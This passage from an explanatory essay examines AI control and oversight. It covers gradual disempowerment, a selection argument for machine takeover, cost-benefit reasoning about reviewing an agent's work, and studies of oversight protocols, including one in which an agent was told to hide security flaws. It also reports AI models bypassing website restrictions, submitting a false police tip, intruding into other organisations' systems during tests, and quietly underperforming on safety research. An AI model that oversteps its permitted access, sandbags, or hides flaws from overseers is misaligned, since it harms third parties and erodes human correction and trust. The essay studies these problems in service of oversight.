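They extend the argument from companies to economies and governments. Both now serve people, they argue, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but even more because both need people in order to function. About 60% of American GDP pays for labour. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate, as the armed units in Leipzig did in 1989. States funded by oil depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, every state could become like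 that.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the problem. If the state taxed AI companies and shared out the money, for example, citizens would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. The researchers conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their developers' intentions would not be enough, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

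In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson doubts that this would disempower everyone. People who lose their wages can still own capital, AI systems can invest it for them, and governments can tax whatever AI earns. Some people would own far more than others, so he expects power to end up with a few people unless the AI systems are misaligned. He guesses that everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. Perhaps a few dozen people control the leading states and AI companies, and with alignment solved, they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and strong reasons to cooperate.

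If Davidson is right, some people stay in control of AI, but most don't. His argument also relies on formal ownership continuing to bring real control. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, but the king has no say in how much. This shows that a title can long outlive the power that once went with it, although the monarchy didn't lose its power through gradual drift alone, since Parliament fought a civil war against one king and executed him.

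Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. In their account, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, whereas people usually notice what a technology is doing to them and organise against it. The criticism is fair, and such opposition makes a smooth decline less likely. Conflict could still raise the hazard, because a government that fears losing a war has a strong reason to hand more decisions to its AI systems.

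Davidson argues that a gradual problem, unlike a sudden takeover, gives people time to study it and respond with AI's help. But he also describes a scenario in which people have plenty of time and don't use it, and he finds it more convincing than he expected. In this scenario, AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, people who profit from them adopt beliefs that justify handing over more, and most customers prefer systems that play down the danger.

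Competition is a good reason to think that the hazard won't fall by itself. People may still be able to lower it, because a rule that binds every competitor removes the advantage of breaking it. For control to last indefinitely, the rule must also bind every new competitor.

### Selection among the machines' parts

Forrest Landry, a philosopher and systems theorist, makes a stronger claim, that selection would defeat any controller, even if the controller were itself a superintelligence with good intentions. Remmelt Ellen (2023), in *The Control Problem: Unsolved or Unsolvable?*, sets out the argument, which goes roughly like this:

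1. Some day, machines maintain themselves and make all their own parts without human help.
2. Any controller has to detect the effects of those parts, predict where the effects will lead, compare this with what people need, and correct the difference. It can do this for only a tiny fraction of the effects.
3. Among the effects it misses, some happen to help the parts that caused them to last or to multiply, so those parts become more common. Nobody has to intend this.
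4. Machines thrive in conditions that would kill people. Making silicon chips, for instance, takes temperatures above 1,400 °C.
5. Over time the machines therefore change the planet to suit themselves, and people die out.

On this view, correcting errors makes matters worse because it removes the harmful variants the controller can detect and leaves the others to spread. Landry estimates that the whole process would take less than 500 years. Ellen's essay gives reasons why it would be fast but no calculation to support the estimate, so the estimate deserves little weight.

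The third step is the weakest. A controller can miss nearly all effects and still catch the ones that matter, as a thermostat does. Mitchell Porter, who debated the argument with Ellen, said that control is not logically impossible, because whether a mind can manage such a problem depends on the mind and the world. He suggested safeguards so redundant that all of them would have to fail at once. He also cited India's Hindus, who have long refused to eat cows although eating them might be useful. Ellen answered that redundancy works for machines whose behaviour stays the same, but these machines would keep learning, and that even a small group without the restraint could spread. Another reader thought Ellen had asserted rather than proved that selection must prevail.

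Selection requires variants that pass on their differences. A controller could prevent this variation by allowing only exact copies of approved software, which computers can verify bit by bit. Ellen's reply about learning applies here too, because machines that never changed would never learn anything new. The same dilemma returns, since variation is a source of both innovation and drift. But the controller could let a few machines learn in isolation and copy only what passed its tests.

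Lo and Zhao's model gives some support to each side, because correcting AI systems can favour deception in it, as Landry claims, but doesn't have to. The systems multiply in proportion to their success, and helping people slows their growth. Selection can still favour helping if systems that share hardware or software sometimes fail together and people choose to restore the ones that helped. In one version, people can also cut the growth of systems that look selfish, as a penalty. With the numbers in their example, truly helpful systems outgrow all the others when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, selfish systems grow faster than helpful ones. Above it, systems that only pretend to help do best, because people sometimes penalise the helpful ones by mistake.

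The favourable results weaken or disappear once AI systems can recover from failures without people. In 52% of 1,000 simulations of partly self-sufficient AI, helpfulness became common enough within ten human generations for people to keep thriving. The simulations differed only in when failures struck. If people stop controlling the systems and stop rewarding the helpful ones in particular, a group of fully helpful systems that gives up 5% of its growth can shrink, relative to its selfish rivals, to about 8% of its former size in 50 generations of AI.

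Landry's first step therefore matters most. It assumes that people have already let machines run every mine, chip factory and power station without human involvement. If people kept control of one essential part of production, they could still halt the rest. Landry's argument is an excellent reason to keep that control, but competition might make them give it up.

### Control as a bridge

All of this would matter much less if control had to last only a limited time. If the risk of failure is 1% a year, control has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years. For a 99% chance of lasting ten years, the risk can be as high as 0.1% a year, but for the same chance of lasting a thousand years, it can be no higher than 0.001%.

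The engineer Eric Drexler proposes aiming for temporary control in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He assumes a situation in which AI can already improve itself, nobody understands how it works inside, people will use it anyway, and no full solution is ready. "Transitional" safety measures could then give people time to study the problem, allow experiments, and perhaps let people use superintelligence to work on controlling superintelligence.

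His main measure is to have an AI system compress itself, or another system, into the smallest program that can still learn. Specific plans and facts about the world take up space, so the compression would tend to remove them. People would then teach copies of this learner one narrow subject each, such as aircraft design, and restart them from a saved state so that they didn't accumulate knowledge across tasks. The method assumes that AI will be able to improve itself before it becomes a dangerous agent, or that people can go back to an early version and develop it again more carefully. If the system doing the compressing already had plans of its own, it might not choose reliably what to leave out.

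A bridge has to lead somewhere, and there are at least three places it might lead.

**Better methods.** People might use the time to find a way to control or align AI that works at any level of capability. This assumes that such a method exists, which Yampolskiy denies, and that people can recognise it, even if an AI system they don't fully trust proposes it. The method also has to make the hazard shrink over time, because one that only lowers it to a new constant level would be another bridge to a later solution.

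**A halt to capability growth.** Plan A, a 2026 proposal from the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Gan points out that such an agreement gets harder to keep because computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheating country needs less and less time to get ahead. In his example, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped at the start of the pause, but less than 6 months if it began two years later. Cooperation stays worthwhile for both sides for only about 19 months, or 32 if monitoring costs half as much, while Plan A's pause lasts 60 months. Limiting the growth of computing power as well would keep cooperation worthwhile for longer.

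A permanent halt would also have to be safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) argues that halting progress is not safe if a risky technology already exists, because further progress can bring protection against it and make people rich enough to spend more on safety. A halt therefore works best if it comes before the most dangerous systems exist and if safety research continues.

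**Handing over authority by choice.** Davidson thinks that not handing control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Chin and colleagues suggest that humanity could keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. People would still be in control if they could take back the authority they had given. A permanent transfer would end human control. The AI's goals would then have to stay good through every later change to itself, so its hazard of going wrong, added up over all future time, would also have to be small and finite.

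A handover also counts as a choice only if people could have refused. By the time the grid operator's company formally lets the storm planner work the breakers, it may have gone years without anyone who could do the job. The operator would do better to hand over one district for one winter while she still has her engineers. She would learn a lot if the planner did badly but less if it did well, because a planner seeking control of the whole grid would also do well that winter.

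## How the trade-off shapes the design of oversight

Long before anyone decides on a permanent handover, the grid operator has to decide what the planner may do tonight and whether to review it first. Suppose that a fraction *p* of its results are bad, that a review costs *c* and catches a bad result with probability *q*, and that a bad result costs *L* if it goes ahead. Ignoring good results that reviewers reject by mistake, a review is worth its cost when

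*pqL* > *c*.

How easily she can check a result determines *c* and *q*, and whether she can undo it largely determines *L*. The table applies this to four jobs at her company, with invented figures.

| Job | Cheap to check? | Can she undo it? | *c* | *q* | *L* | Review pays if bad results exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a program that sorts maintenance records | Yes | Yes | $10 | 0.9 | $100 | 1 in 9 |
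| Pay a supplier | Yes | No | $10 | 0.9 | $1 million | 1 in 90,000 |
| Draw up a new rota for repair crews | No | Yes | $20,000 | 0.3 | $50,000 | Never pays |
| Reroute power in a storm | No | No | $20,000 | 0.1 | $50 million | 1 in 250 |

The agent can install its new version of the program without approval. Automated tests catch most faults, and an engineer can restore the old version in a minute.

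A person or a very simple program should compare the account number on a payment with the one in the contract before any money moves. This check prevents almost no innovation, because payments don't need to be inventive.

Experts usually can't tell in advance whether a strange new rota will shorten power cuts. Asking them costs $20,000 and saves at most $15,000 on average, because they catch only 3 bad rotas in 10. They would also probably reject the strangest ideas first. The operator should instead try the rota at one depot for a month and compare it with the others. This limits the scale of the agent's actions without restricting its ideas, but a month is too short to reveal harm that builds up slowly.

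Reviewing the storm plan is worth the cost, but it removes only a tenth of the risk. If 1 plan in 100 is bad, the expected loss falls from $500,000 to $450,000. The operator would do better to change the job. A simulator raises *q*. She can lower *L* by dividing the 900 steps into stages that each end in a state her engineers can hold by hand, and by making sure hospital generators run long enough for her to reverse a mistake. To avoid the remaining risk, she may have to use the engineers' own plan and give up the better one.

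*Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) sorts tasks by risk alone. AI would have full autonomy over routine work such as data entry, work under human supervision in jobs such as content moderation, and only support a human decision-maker in the riskiest work, such as surgery. This scheme is simple to apply and would probably stop a bad payment. For the storm plan, it would give the operator the final decision but make her no better at deciding. Liu and Xu say that control is meaningful only if people understand the system's decisions and can intervene effectively. The operator does not understand the system's decisions, and she may not be able to intervene effectively either.

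The same figures can help her decide how large a capability gap to accept. For work that can be checked reliably, such as a computer-checked proof, she can use the most capable model available. For the storm plan, she should let the gap grow only while *q* stays high, which she can measure by planting faulty plans among the real ones. If her engineers catch 45 of 50 planted faults in plans from this year's model but only 20 of 50 from next year's, she should keep this year's model for that job until she has a better check. This test tends to overestimate *q* because it includes only mistakes that people thought of.

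### An agent that knows when to ask

A human overseer can't review every step, so someone has to decide which ones to review. In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, the agent makes much of that decision, because the human can step in only when it asks. Designers leave the trained agent unchanged and add a layer that decides when to ask. The human decides at the same moment whether to oversee.

Their main guarantee assumes that each side's total payoff has two parts:

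agent's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the human's choices

human's payoff = Φ + a term that depends only on the agent's choices

Suppose the agent gains by switching from asking to acting at some step. Its second term hasn't changed, so the shared part, Φ, must have risen. The human gains the same rise in Φ, plus any change in her own second term. Overman and Bayati assume that this term doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, so being asked has no value to her in itself. Therefore, she can't lose from the switch.

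The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both sides the same payoff. The result is then obvious, because whatever is good for the agent is good for the human. It is harder to get an agent that really has that payoff. In the lava test, the shared payoff was −50 for an unsafe action, −0.1 for asking and −0.1 for overseeing. For a single step, asking and overseeing together are worthwhile if the chance of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%. Designers set the degree of caution by choosing these payoffs.

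Overman and Bayati also prove that if any safe way of working together exists, there is one that needs the least oversight, and neither side acting alone can reduce oversight further without giving up safety. If each correction lowers task performance by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight given to each step relative to the one before. With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the bound is 10.

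The guarantee also allows for imperfect alignment. If each side has private interests worth up to κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can leave the human worse off by up to 4κ/(1 − γ). With κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 40. As γ approaches 1, so that the distant future counts almost as much as the present, the bound grows without limit. The guarantee therefore offers almost no protection for indefinite control if there is even slight misalignment.

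They also trained language models on 114 tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock when the instructions are unclear about which guests, and tested them on 30 others. At risky steps, the agent asked 99.4% of the time and the overseer stepped in 99.8% of the time. At safe steps, the figures were 3.9% and 2.7%. Both were very selective, but the "human" was another language model, and the researchers had built the tasks so that asking and overseeing together always avoided the harm. The experiment shows that two models can learn when to consult each other, but it didn't test whether a person would give the right answer.

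The proposal depends on shaping what the agent wants, because an agent that doesn't want to ask faces no constraint. An overseer could check for failure by reviewing a random sample of the steps the agent took without asking. If she would have stopped some of them, the agent isn't asking often enough.

### Caution that rises after failures

The same two researchers take the choice away from the agent in a second proposal. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have several weak overseers score each action the agent proposes, and also score a safe default action. The penalty Δ for an action is the sum of the differences between its scores and the default's. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

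*U* − λΔ,

where *U* is how much the agent favours the action and λ is the degree of caution.

Suppose the storm planner gives its best plan 0.9 and the engineers' standard plan 0.3, and the overseers' scores for the two differ by 1.2 in total. The new plan wins if 0.9 − 1.2λ is more than 0.3, which means λ must be below 0.5. If λ is above 0.5, the new plan loses, even if the overseers don't agree on what is wrong with it or don't understand it.

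The system adjusts λ after each action, so nobody has to know the right value in advance. It observes the loss ℓ, which in the simplest case is 1 for a bad outcome and 0 for a harmless one, and adds η(ℓ − α) to λ. Here α is the rate of bad outcomes people are willing to accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 0.3, λ rises by 0.285 after a bad outcome and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one, so it takes 19 harmless outcomes to offset one bad one.

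If λ̄ is a level of caution at which the system always chooses the default, and λ₀ is where it starts, the average loss over *n* actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/*n*.

With λ̄ = 3 and λ₀ = 0, this gives 16% after 100 actions and 6% after 1,100. The result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. But it requires the default to be harmless, the overseers to score every other action at least slightly differently from the default, and someone to find out afterwards whether each action caused harm.

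Overman and Bayati tested the method on 300 real software problems. A Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three solutions to each, with different amounts of effort, and the one with the least effort was the default. About half the time, the researchers secretly told the agent to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten overseers, all calls to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each solution alongside a few random files.

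| Method | Chosen solutions with a hidden flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No oversight | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of flaws stayed close to the target or below it, but the system lost much of the benefit of the thorough solutions. Those solutions beat the default by 17 points, and at a target of 5%, the system kept only 2.3 of those points.

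Ignoring the overseers and choosing at random would have worked nearly as well. If the system had picked the thorough solution at random 9% of the time and used the default otherwise, about 5% of its choices would have had a flaw and it would have solved about 13.5% of the problems. The guarantee comes from the feedback after each action. The overseers' judgement determines how much useful work gets through, and here it added less than a percentage point to the share of problems solved. Perfect overseers would have accepted only the clean thorough solutions, and the system would have solved about 20% of the problems with no flaws, assuming flawed solutions are as likely to work as clean ones. Better checking could therefore have made the system much safer and more useful.

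Caution doesn't always reduce performance this much. In a text adventure game that scores players for ethics as well as success, a target of 15% cut violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward.

This method limits the agent's output and relies on weaker overseers to make the limit bearable. It fails if the rate of harm stays above the target, and it wastes the agent's ability if it does no better than a lottery. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that it doesn't suit extremely rare catastrophes. The grid operator wouldn't accept bad outcomes in 5% of storms, and if she set the target at one in a million, the system would still become more cautious only after the first disaster. She would also need a harmless default, but doing nothing in a storm may black out a hospital.

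### When a rule blocks the task

Sometimes an agent cannot finish its job without breaking a limit set on it. In September 2026 Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct to guide its models from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had acknowledged this trade-off a year earlier, when it promised to put human control ahead of maximum capability, as reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025).

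Badly written rules will cause some needless failures. A storm planner that is forbidden to overload a power line would stop without a plan even if a two-minute overload could keep a hospital's power on. The operator can prevent some of these failures by having the planner report which rule stopped it and suggest an exception, which she then grants or refuses. The rule no longer constrains the planner if she grants every exception.

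The model also has to fail openly, because an overseer can respond to a refusal but may mistake quiet failure for a lack of ability. When OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had quietly done worse work on safety research, it said that an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

Microsoft's rule depends on the model deferring, and the company published the draft before using it in training, so nobody knows how well its models will comply. A good test would be to give a model tasks it can finish only by breaking a rule, some in settings that don't look like tests, and count how often it finishes them.

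Current models don't reliably stop. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions on real websites or submitted forms it should not have, sometimes on American government sites. Anthropic found minimal harm. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that in one case a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A form like that is in the same category as the payment to the supplier, since a person could have judged it in seconds and nobody could take it back.

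Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The UK's AI Security Institute also no longer gives models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. In one such test, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

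Cutting access limits what the models can do, whatever their motives, but a test without the live internet can't show how a model behaves on it. The measure also fails if the connection is still open without anyone knowing, as happened in four earlier incidents. Testers told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the real internet, and it got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these incidents and missed the fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found no other case as serious, but how reassuring that is depends on how well Claude spots misbehaviour by other versions of Claude.

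Such searches find harm only after it has happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that acts earlier. It watches for attempts to get out of a test environment, and when it detects one, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. If later searches turn up attempts that the classifier let through, it isn't good enough to rely on alone.

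### Buying time

Developers can also slow the growth of the capability gap. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

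The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is one day for every two or three weeks of delay, perhaps partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its rivals haven't stopped. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress and could be far off, but a pause by one company clearly postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than the length of the pause.

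This is a very small-scale example of control as a bridge, and its value depends on what Anthropic does with the six weeks. If it starts training in January with the same security and methods, the delay will have achieved almost nothing. The 14-day wait would look too short if testers kept finding serious faults in the third or fourth week.

### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which include safety components in the supply of electricity. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their abilities and limits, notice when something is wrong, override or ignore their output, and stop them in a safe state. Overseers must also stay aware of the human tendency to trust machines too much. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, at least two qualified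 people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Under the Act's original timetable, Article 14 was to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states' governments later backed new dates of 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products such as medical devices.

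Article 14 assumes that a person can oversee a system that is better than she is at its task, as long as its designers give her the right means. For the storm planner, the requirement for a safe stop would be valuable because it would push the designers towards plans that can be interrupted safely, even if those plans performed somewhat worse. The requirement that the operator understand the system is harder to meet. A company could train her and give her a screen and a button, and she might still approve everything. Regulators could detect this by planting bad outputs and counting how many she overrides.

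The United States has no comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it relies mainly on the regulator's evaluators to recognise a dangerous model. The bill would fail if they passed a model that later did serious harm. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This adds a check before a model is widely used, but OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face during a test, and Claude's four intrusions also happened in tests. If the worst incidents keep happening before release, a check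 at release comes too late to prevent them.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would start oversight earlier by placing government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Liability is the economists' remedy for unreliable agents, but it works only if people can trace the harm and a court can still collect damages. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. This measure comes closest to Yampolskiy's position because it treats the capability gap itself as the danger, but it would fail if development moved to countries without such limits. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start, by which time companies will probably have replaced today's models several times.
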